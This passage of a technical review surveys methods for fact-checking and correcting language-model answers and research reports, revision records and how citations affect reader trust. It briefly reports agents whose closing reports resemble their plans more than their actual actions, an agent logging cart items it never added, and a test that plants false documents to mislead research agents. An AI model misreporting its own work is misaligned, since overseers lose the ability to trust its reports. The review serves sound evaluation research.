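Mulakkayala and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether the repaired answers were complete, useful or readable, or which version readers would prefer. They do not recommend any of the three repairs over the others. People have rated other systems' repairs, mostly in small studies, but none of those studies compared deletion, replacement and rewriting with one another.

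The best evidence comes from *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026). In this study, GPT-4o wrote answers from treatment guidelines, checked each claim against newly retrieved passages and rewrote the claims it rejected. Medical experts then compared the first and final answers.

| Questions | Answers | Better after repair | Worse after repair |
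| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prostate cancer (used to develop the system) | 50 | 10 | 4 |
| Prostate and breast cancer | 60 | 6 | 0 |
| Real patient cases from a hospital's tumor board | 40 | 20 | 3 |
| Neurology | 65 | 5 | 2 |

Overall, 41 answers improved and 9 got worse. The comparison is fair because the first answers had already drawn on the guidelines. The second set had the most careful rating, done by four physicians who worked blind, and the gain there was 6 answers in 60. The large gain on real patient cases rests mostly on one rater's judgments, and that rater was supervised by the researcher who had written the prompts.

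GPT-4o's flags were correct 66% to 100% of the time, depending on the set, so the rewriter received few sound claims that it could make worse. Other models did less well on the 50 development questions. Qwen 3 32B improved 18% of its answers and worsened 16%, while OpenBioLLM 70B, a medical model, improved 4% and worsened 10%. Only a model judge scored completeness and clarity, and it found almost no change in either for GPT-4o.

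*Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries* (Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes, 2025) tested two methods that use web searches to repair summaries. The summaries contained planted errors and had known correct versions. Twenty-five people rated ten repaired summaries from each method and preferred the lighter edits. They gave an average of 0.68 to RARR, which stayed close to the original wording, and 0.54 to Chain-of-Verification. Chain-of-Verification had shortened answers in earlier tests, but here it often made the summaries longer. One of its summaries reported the arrest of a company's chief executive and then said there was no information about the arrest. The raters did not score the unrepaired summaries, so the study can't show whether either method improved them.

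Added material can also make readers prefer an answer for reasons other than accuracy. In *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (2025), three people compared original and repaired answers to 50 factual questions without knowing which was which. They preferred the original in 8 cases, mostly simple questions where the repaired answer gave more detail than needed. When they preferred the repaired answer, they cited its corrections, but also its wider coverage, clearer structure and added examples.

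## Checking and correcting long reports

A research agent is a language model that runs a series of web searches, reads what it finds and writes a long report with citations. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) found that one report can contain hundreds of checkable statements, and that a single difficult statement can take a specialist hours to check.

Long reports are hard to check for reasons besides their length. A sentence such as "this method performed better" means little without the paragraphs before it, so the verifier needs the whole report. A conclusion may also combine a result from one paper with a definition from another, so no single passage supports it. Even a small mismatch in expertise makes checking harder. In a pilot, specialists in one branch of language-model research were often slower and made more mistakes when they checked a report on a neighboring branch.

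### What a citation shows

A common shortcut is to measure citation recall, the share of claims that the cited sources support. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) reports that current research agents score poorly on it. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models and found that their links usually worked and led to relevant pages. Factual accuracy was the weakest of the study's three measures for every provider, and it fell when the models searched more.

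A claim can be true even when its citation is bad. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) describes a report that said the UK competition regulator closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024. The report cited the regulator's page, which gives the closing date as November 3. Another report correctly said that Synopsys acquired Ansys for $35 billion, but cited a page that had never existed. A citation check would flag both claims, and a system that deleted both would remove the correct claim about Synopsys.

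The opposite error, a false claim that matches its citation, is harder to catch. It can occur when the source is outdated, disputed or wrong. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark, therefore has its judge assess separately whether the citation supports the claim and whether the claim is true, and it doesn't count a page that fails to load as a factual error.

### FactCorrector: weighing all the evidence on a claim

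In *FACTCORRECTOR*, Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026) introduce a system for correcting long answers when sources may conflict.

1. A model splits the answer into self-contained claims.
2. The system searches Google for each claim and keeps the top three results, with up to 4,000 characters from each page.
3. A model estimates how likely each passage is to support or contradict each claim, and how the passages relate to one another.
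4. The system combines these estimates into a probability that each claim is true. Above 0.5 the claim counts as true and below 0.5 as false. At exactly 0.5, for example when no passage bears on it, the claim counts as unverified.
5. The rewriting model receives the original answer, the false and unverified claims, and every passage linked to a false claim, labeled as supporting or contradicting it. Its instructions are to ignore its own knowledge and remove unverified claims that the passages can't settle.
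6. The system scores the new version in the same way and keeps it only if its factual precision is higher. It can then repeat the process.

A simplified calculation shows how step 4 works. Suppose two passages each support a claim with probability 0.8, and a third contradicts it with probability 0.9. If all three are reliable and independent, the odds that the claim is true are

$$\frac{0.8}{0.2} \times \frac{0.8}{0.2} \times \frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx 1.8$$

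That is a probability of about 0.64, so the claim is kept. But if the two supporting pages had copied the same mistake, they would outweigh the correct page.

When sources conflict, the rewriter is supposed to reflect the disagreement. In one example from its prompt, a passage says that George has three siblings and then names four. The sample correction is "Either George has three siblings, or George has four siblings." This is safer than the original claim but leaves the number of siblings unresolved.

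### Testing the method on data it helped to make

The researchers also built a dataset called VELI5 from questions on the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. Half of its 17,522 answers are those Reddit users voted highest, and the other half are deliberately false answers written by the Mixtral model. FactCorrector then wrote the "ground-truth" corrections. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested FactCorrector on 200 items from this dataset, which it had helped create.

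The main comparison uses a program called FactReasoner to score each method's output against Google results rather than against those corrections, which makes it less circular. However, FactCorrector's verifier is also based on FactReasoner, and the verifier and the scoring program ran on the same language model, which gives FactCorrector an advantage over the other methods.

The table shows factual precision on VELI5. Each column uses a different model for both correcting and judging.

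| Method | Llama 3.3 70B | Mixtral 8x22B | Granite 4.0 Small | GPT-OSS 120B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original answers | 78% | 70% | 74% | 62% |
| CRITIC (repeated search and revision) | 90% | 88% | 86% | 58% |
| Retrieval Augmented Correction | 91% | 86% | 88% | 85% |
| Rewriting from memory | 95% | 91% | 94% | 72% |
| Rewriting from a search on the question | 96% | 91% | 86% | 79% |
| FactCorrector | 97% | 93% | 93% | 84% |

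FactCorrector gained 21 points on average, but rewriting from memory gained 17 without using any evidence. When rewriting from memory, the model was told not to copy the original, so it was more or less answering the question afresh. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from replacing a Reddit answer or a deliberate falsehood with a competent model's own answer. FactCorrector's advantage over rewriting from memory was statistically significant only with GPT-OSS (the other p-values were 0.36 to 0.68), so the tests by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues don't support their claim that it significantly outperformed every rival.

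Another problem is that the scores depend on which model does the judging. In the top row, all four models judged the same original answers, but the scores range from 62% to 78%, a gap almost as large as FactCorrector's average gain.

The corrected answers were also longer. With GPT-OSS, the average number of claims rose from 8 to 15, so the number of unsupported claims fell only from about 3.0 to 2.4. The number of supported claims rose from about 5 to 13.

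Llama 3.3's answers to history questions needed less correction. FactCorrector raised precision by one to three points with three of the models and lowered it by two points with GPT-OSS.

A high score doesn't guarantee a good answer either. One VELI5 question is what a rainbow would look like if sunlight were polarized, and the false answer is that no rainbow would form. The correction is that one would form but "its appearance might change", followed by a discussion of sunglasses and the polarization of ordinary rainbows. It omits that parts of the bow would be much dimmer, yet it scored 0.97 on a measure that combines precision and recall.

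The most useful evidence comes from people who checked 30 of the corrections claim by claim. FactCorrector fixed 67% of the incorrect claims, but it fully preserved only 61% of the correct ones and lost 28%. Answers averaged 2.3 incorrect and 4.4 correct claims, so it fixed roughly 1.6 errors and lost 1.2 correct claims per answer. A lost claim isn't necessarily a new error, but the corrections are too unreliable to treat as ground truth.

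Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also gave FactCorrector 100 true claims, each with one supporting and one contradicting passage. A judge found that the output kept the original meaning for 60 of the claims with Llama and for up to 97 with other models. The deliberately added contradictions make this a hard test, but real searches also return pages that disagree.

### Retrieval Augmented Correction and its 30% gain

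Retrieval Augmented Correction, one of the competing methods in the table, searches once for the whole question and uses the results to correct each claim. *RAC* (Li and Flanigan, 2025) reports improvements of up to 30%, with the largest gains for small models that had written without searching. On biographies, for example, the method raised Llama 2 7B's factual precision from 48.7% to 79.8%. But the same model scored 90.2% when it read the search results before writing, and correction then added only 1.3 points.

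When GPT-4o searched before writing, correction raised its score from 92.7% to 92.9% on biographies and from 82.9% to 83.0% on another set of long answers. Writing from memory and then correcting sometimes worked better than searching first. GPT-4o's biographies scored 94.7% this way, two points higher than when it searched first. All three small open models also did better this way on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

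Li and Flanigan found that correcting every claim introduced errors when most of the claims were already right. For answers written with search, their system therefore changes only claims that the documents contradict. Unlike FactCorrector, it keeps claims that the documents don't mention, because removing them made the results worse in early tests.

In the FactCorrector tests, the original answers averaged between 8 and 21 claims, depending on the dataset and the model that split the answers into claims. Li and Flanigan tested biographies and answers to single questions. Neither study shows how well these methods would correct a full research report.

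### DeepFact's broad and detailed searches

DeepFact checks full reports but does not correct them. Its verifier, DeepFact-Eval, first reads the whole report to work out what a sentence means in context. It then runs broad searches to find relevant documents and has a model summarize them. Because a summary may leave out a detail needed to judge the claim, the verifier also queries each document with specific questions about the claim. If the evidence is still insufficient, it searches again until it runs out of budget.

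The test set has 621 sentences from 15 reports, and each sentence is labeled supported or unsupported. Calling every sentence supported would have been right about 60% of the time.

| Verifier | Accuracy | Cost per claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FIRE, the search-or-answer system described earlier | 58.5% | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher, a general research agent | 69.1% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten related claims at a time | 76.3% | $0.21 |
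| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | 83.4% | $1.16 |

All of these ran on GPT-4.1, but with GPT-5, DeepFact-Eval reached 87.2%. Older fact-checkers that rely on search snippets tended to reject true claims because the evidence was spread across a document. GPT-Researcher accepted almost every supported claim, but a third of the claims it accepted were unsupported.

DeepFact-Eval wrongly flagged 12% of the supported claims and missed more than a fifth of the unsupported ones. Checking 100 claims one at a time would cost about $116.

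### What four rounds of expert labels showed

To build the test set, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues recruited PhD students to check reports on questions from their own specialties. The researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among the rest. They made 120 of these by altering real sentences to make them wrong. The students knew there were hidden tests, and their full pay depended on passing them.

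After the first round, the students reviewed the verdicts of progressively stronger verifiers. If a verifier disagreed with the current label, it had to give its evidence, and the student decided which case was better. The label changed if the student accepted the verifier's challenge.

| Round | What the experts did | Accuracy on the hidden claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Checked claims alone | 60.8% |
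| 1 | Reviewed SmolAgents, a general agent, with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% |
| 2 | Reviewed DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% |
| 3 | Reviewed DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% |

Based on the published breakdown, the experts were right on 87 of the 143 claims before the first review round. The review led them to correct 32 mistakes and abandon 4 right answers, which left them right on 115 claims. On 19 other claims, they kept their right answers when the agent was wrong. The experts and the agent were both wrong on 16 claims, and none of these improved.

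These results make a single human pass a poor standard of truth for technical reports. A perfect verifier would score only 60.8% against labels that are 60.8% accurate, and one that repeated the experts' mistakes would score higher. Most of the hidden claims contained planted errors, and anyone who rejected all of them would have scored 84%, so the figure doesn't mean that experts misjudge 39% of ordinary claims. The study also had no group that rechecked the claims without an agent, so some of the improvement may have come from spending more time on them.

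The researchers acknowledge that repeatedly updating the labels could tune them to a verifier's tendencies. DeepFact-Eval supplied the challenges in two of the three review rounds and was then scored against the resulting labels. Most of the competing verifiers were never used to challenge the labels. The researchers say this was because no competitor had done better than DeepFact-Eval on the hidden claims.

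They also tested DeepFact-Eval on two older datasets, where its accuracy was 84.6% and 82.0%. After they re-examined the cases in which it disagreed with the labels, its accuracy rose to 94.7% and 93.0%. Some of those labels were probably wrong, but rechecking only the disagreements can raise a verifier's score and cannot lower it.

### Claims without a citation

A citation check skips any claim that has no citation. In *DeepResearchEval*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used an agent running on GPT-5-mini to check claims whether or not they were cited. The agent divides a report into parts, extracts statements about things such as numbers, dates and people, searches the web for each one, and labels it right, wrong or unknown. The researchers applied it to 900 reports from nine commercial systems, collected between August and November 2025. The table gives averages per report for five of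 the systems.

| System | Statements | Right | Wrong | Unknown | Share right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manus | 57.9 | 47.7 | 2.2 | 8.0 | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.0 | 66.7 | 4.2 | 16.2 | 77% |
| DeepSeek | 25.1 | 19.2 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.3 | 34.8 | 6.2 | 16.4 | 61% |
| Perplexity | 61.3 | 36.2 | 9.1 | 16.1 | 59% |

Gemini and DeepSeek had almost the same share of right statements, but Gemini's reports contained more than three times as many right statements and twice as many wrong ones. For every system, "unknown" was more common than "wrong", so a low share of right statements doesn't necessarily mean that a report contains many false ones.

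A separate rating of the reports' quality was based on coverage, insight and clarity, and left out factual accuracy. Claude ranked second of the nine systems on quality but eighth on the share of correct statements, while Manus ranked eighth on quality and first on correct statements. The quality rating was therefore little guide to the accuracy of these reports.

The checking agent agreed with human experts on 73% of 80 statements. An expert re-examined 20 disagreements with help from GPT-5.2 and found the agent right in 70% of them. Re-examining only disagreements misses any mistakes that the agent and the first experts shared.

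### Whether correction makes reports more accurate

DeepFact and DeepResearchEval show that verifiers can find many errors in reports, but neither system changes the reports. The same limit applies to the error counts in *KAPPA* (2026), which describes a system that checks proofs in statistics papers. A separate fact-checking step found between 9 and 25 problems, most of them minor, in each of 12 draft reports, but those counts can't show how many it missed.

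*DealsFlow* (2026) has figures from before and after correction, but people did the checking. Two reviewers rated 240 cited claims in 20 reports on possible venture-capital investments and found 84.2% fully supported. Their review led to 29 corrections in 14 of the reports, and the number of unsupported claims fell from 10 to 2. Twelve of the corrections toned down claims that went further than the evidence. Six added important issues that the reports had left out, which a claim-by-claim check would not have found.

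*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of automatic correction for full reports. The researchers placed false documents among the sources available to research agents and counted how often the final report adopted the false conclusion. Reports by DeerFlow, an open-source agent, did so 60% to 76% of the time, depending on the language model. After a second agent running on the same model checked each finished report claim by claim and rewrote it, the rate fell to between 20% and 58%.

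The correction helped, but the second agent searched the same contaminated sources, so it could find the false document again and accept it. Zhu and colleagues had kept only documents that five models, including the three behind the research agents, all identified as misleading when checking each one individually. Those three models still adopted the documents' conclusions when writing reports.

The timing of the false document also mattered. Across two open-source agents, the average adoption rate was 40.5% when the document was present from the start and 85.5% when it appeared just before the agent wrote the report. An agent that finds a false source early has more chances to find evidence against it, which is a reason to check sources before writing as well as afterward. The experiment tracked only the planted conclusion, so it doesn't show whether the rewriting made the rest of the report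 more or less accurate.

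## Recording what was checked and changed

Readers of a corrected report often can't see which facts the system changed, or on what evidence. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system that tries to show this. It takes finished text from any language model and returns a revised version with an "attribution report", a short list of web passages that support the text. In the news-summary test described earlier, readers preferred RARR's light edits.

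### How RARR revises a text

PaLM, a large Google model from 2022, does the writing and judging.

1. PaLM reads the text and writes questions covering everything in it that needs support. It does this three times, and the system pools the questions.
2. For each question, the system searches Google, cuts the top five pages into four-sentence passages and keeps the most relevant passage.
3. PaLM states the answer that the text implies and the answer that the passage implies, then decides whether they disagree.
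4. If they do, PaLM identifies the conflicting words and rewrites them, changing as little else as possible. The system rejects very large edits.
5. The system repeats steps 3 and 4 for each passage, always working on the latest version of the text.
6. It selects up to five passages for the attribution report.

One worked example in the prompts is a text saying that the nostrils take turns doing most of the breathing and switch every 45 minutes during sleep. A passage gives the interval as about two hours, so the edit changes only the number.

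The test for disagreement in step 3 prevents needless edits. When Gao and colleagues removed it, PaLM changed "ocean currents" to "ballast water" in a text about how a starfish reached the Great Barrier Reef. The retrieved passage said only that ships' ballast water is a major route for invasive species in general.

In step 6, the system chooses the set of passages that best covers the questions, whether or not those passages led to an edit. If it used more than five passages, the attribution report may leave out the one behind a particular change. The report therefore helps a reader check the finished text but doesn't show how it was revised.

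### Support gained and text preserved

Gao and colleagues measured attribution as the share of sentences that human annotators judged fully supported by the passages in the report. An editor could get a perfect score by replacing the whole text with a passage it had found, so they also measured preservation:

$$\text{preservation} = \text{intent} \times \max\left(1 - \frac{\text{edit distance}}{\text{length of original}},\ 0\right)$$

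Intent is 1 if an annotator judges that the revision fully keeps the purpose of the original, and 0 otherwise. Edit distance is the number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced. The combined score is the harmonic mean of attribution and preservation.

The two comparison editors were EFEC, trained on single sentences from Wikipedia, and the revision step of LaMDA, a Google dialog model. Each editor revised 150 test passages of each type.

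| Text | Editor | Supported before | Supported after | Preservation | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual answers | EFEC | 35.4% | 48.3% | 10.4 | 17.1 |
| Factual answers | LaMDA | 18.3% | 30.4% | 21.1 | 24.9 |
| Factual answers | RARR | 35.4% | 43.4% | 83.1 | 57.0 |
| Reasoning | EFEC | 24.5% | 51.7% | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| Reasoning | LaMDA | 15.8% | 27.0% | 33.7 | 30.0 |
| Reasoning | RARR | 24.5% | 31.5% | 84.6 | 45.9 |
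| Dialog | EFEC | 13.2% | 48.7% | 23.7 | 31.9 |
| Dialog | LaMDA | 16.0% | 27.1% | 12.0 | 16.6 |
| Dialog | RARR | 13.2% | 28.3% | 78.1 | 41.5 |

EFEC raised attribution the most, largely by deleting text. One passage named the head of India's 7th Central Pay Commission, which reviewed government salaries, and said that the commission was created in 2014 and reported in 2016. EFEC cut this to one sentence about the creation date. RARR changed 2016 to 2015, the correct year, and left the rest unchanged.

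The combined score makes RARR look better than it is, because it strongly rewards leaving text alone. An editor that attached RARR's passages to the factual answers and changed nothing would score 100 on preservation and about 52 combined, compared with RARR's 57. It would also easily beat both rivals on the factual answers and the reasoning. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the rivals weren't built for this task.

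Gao and colleagues stress that attribution is also different from accuracy. To test accuracy, they had PaLM read each text and extract a short answer to the original question. RARR's revisions raised the accuracy of these answers by roughly 5% on the factual questions. On the reasoning questions, accuracy fell slightly with all three editors. One reason is that RARR can correct a fact without correcting the conclusion drawn from it. For example, it changed the number of fingers on each of Homer Simpson's hands from five to four but left in the conclusion that he could count to five on one hand.

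More than half of the sentences in RARR's factual answers still lacked full support after revision. RARR tends to keep claims for which it finds no evidence. This avoids deleting true claims, but readers who see a list of sources under the text can overestimate how much was checked.

### Tracing a claim back through earlier drafts

RARR compares a finished text with the web. But many systems produce a text in stages, for example by summarizing each chapter of a book, then combining those summaries into a summary of the whole. An error in the final version may have entered at any stage. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes a detector that uses the stored intermediate texts to find that stage. The detector doesn't correct the errors.

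VeriTrail represents the process as a graph. Each node is a piece of text, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the first was part of the input used to produce the second. The source documents have no arrows leading into them, and the final answer has none leading out. VeriTrail splits the final answer into claims and traces each one backward.

1. It starts with the texts that were the direct input to the final answer and gives every sentence in them an ID number.
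2. A model selects the sentences that strongly suggest the claim is true or false, and returns their IDs with a summary. The program discards any ID that doesn't exist, so the model can't add an invented sentence to the trail.
3. A model decides whether the evidence fully supports the claim, doesn't fully support it, or is inconclusive.
4. After a supported or inconclusive verdict, VeriTrail moves back to the inputs of the texts that provided evidence. After an unsupported verdict, it moves back to the inputs of every text it has just checked, in case it overlooked something.
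5. It stops when it has followed the evidence to the source documents, when it has nothing left to check, or after a set number of unsupported verdicts in a row.

Suppose a book summary states that two characters are siblings. The same claim appears in the combined summary behind it and in a chapter summary, but the chapter itself states only that they grew up in the same house. The last "supported" verdict rested on the chapter summary, so VeriTrail traces the error to the step where the model summarized the chapter. If the claim had failed every check, VeriTrail would have traced the error to the final step.

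Working backward also lets VeriTrail skip most of the graph. In the larger of the two tests below, the graph for each question had about 114,000 nodes, and VeriTrail checked at most about 1% of them.

### How well VeriTrail found errors

Existing datasets lacked the intermediate texts, so Metropolitansky and Larson built two new ones. FABLES+ has 734 claims from summaries of 22 books, and 14% of the claims are not fully supported. DiverseSumm+ has 560 claims from answers to 20 questions about 1,479 news articles, and 26% of the claims are not fully supported. GraphRAG, the system that wrote the news answers, extracts people, organizations and their relationships from the articles, writes reports on related groups of them, and uses those reports to answer questions.

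The table shows the share of unsupported claims that each detector caught and the share of its flags that were correct. "Search and judge" retrieves the source passages most similar to the claim and asks a model for a verdict. MiniCheck is a smaller model trained for this kind of check. The last two detectors read the whole source, or as much of it as fits.

| Detector | Books: caught | Books: flags correct | News: caught | News: flags correct |
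| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VeriTrail, stops after one unsupported verdict | 87% | 44% | 90% | 55% |
| VeriTrail, stops after three | 71% | 76% | 56% | 85% |
| Search and judge | 70% | 40% | 58% | 66% |
| MiniCheck | 60% | 30% | 43% | 75% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 31% | 34% | 70% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 18% | 68% | 29% | 61% |

The most informative comparison is between search-and-judge and the version of VeriTrail that continues after a first unsupported verdict, since both used GPT-4o. They caught almost the same share of errors, but VeriTrail raised far fewer false alarms. The version that stops after one unsupported verdict caught more errors, but most of its flags were wrong when it was tested on the books.

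VeriTrail also cost more than search and judge. With GPT-4o, the patient version cost $1.20 per claim for the books and $2.12 for the news, compared with 12 and 4 cents for search and judge. Human annotation cost an estimated $1.65 and $2.41. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, VeriTrail cost 9 to 14 cents per claim, and Metropolitansky and Larson report that it still beat the other methods.

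The researchers tested whether the stored drafts helped by combining VeriTrail's backward tracing with the simpler retrieval used in search and judge, on about a third of the data. With 15 passages retrieved at a time, tracing raised the macro-F1 score on the news from 72 to 78 but lowered it on the books from 67 to 62. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of supported and unsupported claims judged correctly, rose on both. Keeping the intermediate texts therefore made errors easier to detect in the news process, but the result for the books was mixed. The full VeriTrail did better than this combination, so much of its advantage comes from how it selects sentences.

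VeriTrail attributed 47% of the errors it caught in the book summaries to the step that first combined the chunk summaries, and 41% of those it caught in the news answers to GraphRAG's group reports. A developer might use these figures to decide which step to improve, although nobody labeled where the errors actually began. Metropolitansky and Larson found that different versions of VeriTrail mostly agreed on which steps were worst, but versions that follow the same rule could easily make the same mistake.

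### A record for one corrected date

The table shows what a revision record might contain for RARR's correction to the passage about the pay commission. The wording and the evidence come from Gao and colleagues' example, and the other entries are invented.

| Field | Entry | Later question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original claim | India's 7th Central Pay Commission submitted its report in 2016 | What exactly did the system check? |
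| Reason for checking | Three of five sampled drafts gave another year | Why did it check this claim and not the one before it? |
| Search query | When did the 7th Central Pay Commission submit its report? | Did the query favor the draft's answer? |
| Evidence | "submitted its report on November 19, 2015", with the page address and a saved copy | Does the source really say this? |
| Retrieved | December 4, 2026, 09:14 UTC | Has the page changed since? |
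| Verdict | Contradicted | Was the claim false, or had the system just failed to find support? |
| Old wording | "submitted its report in 2016" | What would restoring the original involve? |
| New wording | "submitted its report in 2015" | Did the edit change anything beyond the disputed year? |
| Model version | Verifier 3.1, editor 2.4, prompt set 12 | Which other answers need rechecking if this version turns out to be faulty? |

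The record should include the search query so that anyone reviewing the decision can see which search the system ran. The query's wording affects what the system finds. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a text said that California produces the most peaches. A search using that sentence returned an article that agreed, while a search using the neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" returned one naming South Carolina.

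The version of the checking program matters because a verdict is only as reliable as the program that produced it. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a test of whether models can fix software and prove the fix correct, records which code produced each of its 48,227 outcomes. If that code later changes, the old result is only "a historical claim". The project also keeps the failed attempts to find faults in each specification so later audits can reuse them.

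For factual answers, the equivalent is to log searches that found nothing and claims that passed. A record of changes alone would contain one entry for the pay commission passage, and a reader couldn't tell whether the system had confirmed the 2014 creation date or never checked it.

The other fields in a record depend on its use. The writing system *Paper Pilot* (2026) also logs missing information, assumptions, unresolved risks and the decisions of the person responsible for the manuscript. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) uses PROV, a web standard for describing where data came from, to link each claim to its evidence, the model version that drafted it and the person who approved it. An auditor can then look up every claim that relies on a withdrawn source. A record also lets people challenge a verdict. In DeepFact, for example, experts could overturn a label after seeing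 a verifier's evidence.

### Events and explanations

The software logs each query when it sends it and the new wording when it makes an edit. If someone later asks the model why it changed a date, the model generates a new explanation. That explanation may be right, but the model can also produce a plausible account of a search that never took place.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared logs with the agents' closing reports in 5,851 sessions in which agents wrote software for real developers. The logs contained 355,942 actions, such as reading a file or running a test. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven, and a model that read only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log. The more an agent had departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than its actual actions.

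The first figure probably exaggerates the gap, because the method matches each statement to at most one action, so "I updated all twelve files" would count as mentioning one edit. A useful summary also leaves out some actions on purpose. The study can't show how often the reports were false, because the model that judged them was too lenient. A person who read the same logs rejected 37 of the 66 statements the model accepted in a sample. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusions from its verdicts.

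Some records mix what the model did with what was reconstructed later. The system in *Confidently Wrong* (2026) decides whether people meet legal rules and attaches a quotation from the law to each rule it applies. The model is supposed to cite the passage while it writes the rule. If it cites nothing, or cites a source that doesn't exist, the program looks for the most similar passage. That quotation may well support the rule, but it isn't evidence of what the model relied on, so the record should show which method supplied it.

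Similarly, a log of the reasoning a model writes before its verdict shows what the model wrote and when, but that reasoning may not describe the computation that led to the verdict.

### Complete records of wrong decisions

RARR once changed a true statement that the television series *In the Heat of the Night* had aired on NBC from 1988 to 1992. It replaced NBC with MeTV, a channel that broadcasts reruns, after misreading a genuine page that invited people to watch the show there. A record of this edit could be complete and accurate, with the page, the time and both wordings, but it would help someone find the mistake only if they read the page and noticed that it concerned later broadcasts.

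VeriTrail made a comparable mistake in the other direction. A book summary stated that a character was eager to reunite with her husband, Harry. The selected sentences showed that she was eager to see Harry but didn't identify him as her husband. The model accepted the claim even though its stored reasoning included this omission.

A log can also contain false entries if a model writes it. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) trained a model to review research papers while keeping a log of claims, questions and notes, each with its source section and history of updates. Every criticism in the final review has to cite entries in the log, and the program rejects citations to entries that don't exist. Human auditors found that the cited entries supported 98.3% of the points in the reviews, but that only 87.2% of those entries were faithful to the paper under review. Checking the reviews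 against the log alone would not have revealed the unfaithful entries.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes the same thing happening with a pizza order. An agent recorded in its log that it had added three items to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the browser showed only two items.

### Whether keeping records improves accuracy

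No completed experiment seems to have isolated how a revision record affects the accuracy of answers or the speed of a human audit. Such an experiment would need to give people the same revised answers and the same access to sources, but show the record to only some of them.

*Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) describes InkSync, a text editor that stores every change a user accepts from GPT-4. In a study, 35 people used it to customize travel emails, and about half of its suggestions were deliberately false. Without help, participants kept 23.4% of the false suggestions out of their emails. When the editor warned them about new information and offered search queries for checking it, they kept out 43.5%. Participants then audited emails in which InkSync highlighted all the text from the model. With both the warnings and the audit, people prevented or detected 73% of the false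 suggestions.

The stored trace probably helped by directing auditors to the right sentences. But nobody audited an email without the highlighting, so the improvement may have come from checking the email again with a search engine. These percentages also count only false suggestions, so a participant who rejected everything would have scored 100%.

Other studies compare ways of displaying a record. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), people answered questions about ten coding-agent logs. They got 95% right with a visual display, taking 44 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with the agent's ordinary text log. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues redesigned an agent's log, their 12 participants found errors faster but not meaningfully more accurately. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 researchers edited model-written text in much the same way whether they had claim-by-claim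 evidence or ordinary citations. So a readable record can save time, at least for software logs, but the evidence that it leads to better corrections is mixed.

In an experiment in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), machine-learning researchers try to find errors planted in a paper that an agent wrote. One group gets the agent's saved work and AI assistants that can answer questions about it, while the other gets the code and is not allowed to use AI. Any difference between the groups could therefore come from the assistants rather than the records.

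*AutoResearch* (2026) sets out a more suitable protocol for studying how people audit an agent's research. In the baseline condition, people receive the agent's output files in their current form. The outcomes include how long people take to find the faulty evidence, how accurately they identify the claims that depend on it, and how many outdated statements they miss. Counting missed statements matters because an audit could be faster only because it was less thorough.

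## How a visible check affects readers' trust

Few readers will open a revision record. They are more likely to notice citations, highlighted words or a label such as "verified". These signs can change how much readers believe an answer, even when the answer is the same.

### A test for the appearance of rigor

A verification pass offers the appearance of rigor when signs of checking raise readers' trust more than the checking raises accuracy. One way to test for this is to count the errors readers believe. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong and readers accept half of those, so they believe 100 errors. A verification pass then fixes 20 of the wrong answers, and the product starts to display citations. If readers now accept 60% of the remaining 180 wrong answers, they believe 108 errors, even though the answers are more accurate.

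If the pass removes a share $r$ of the errors, and the signs make readers more likely to accept a wrong answer by a share $s$, readers believe fewer errors only when

$$(1-r)(1+s) < 1$$

A pass that removes 10% of the errors loses its benefit once the visible sign of checking raises acceptance of wrong answers by about 11%. To measure $s$, researchers have to show people the same answers with and without the sign. They also need to know which answers are wrong, since extra trust in a right answer does no harm.

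### Citations that few people check

Li and Aral (2025) ran a preregistered experiment, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*, with a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. The participants read answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine queries, on topics such as gun control and vaccine schedules. They rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was. Some participants saw the answers with reference links, and others saw the same text without them.

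The links significantly raised both trust in the answer and willingness to share it. Valid links had the same effect as broken, invalid or made-up ones. The text was the same with or without links, so none of the extra trust reflected a more accurate answer. The experiment measured ratings, so it doesn't show how often people believed a particular false statement.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked ChatGPT their own questions. Each answer came with zero, one or five numbered citations. Some participants got links to relevant web pages, and others got random links from other people's questions. Even the relevant pages did not influence the answers, because the system searched for them only after ChatGPT had written its answer.

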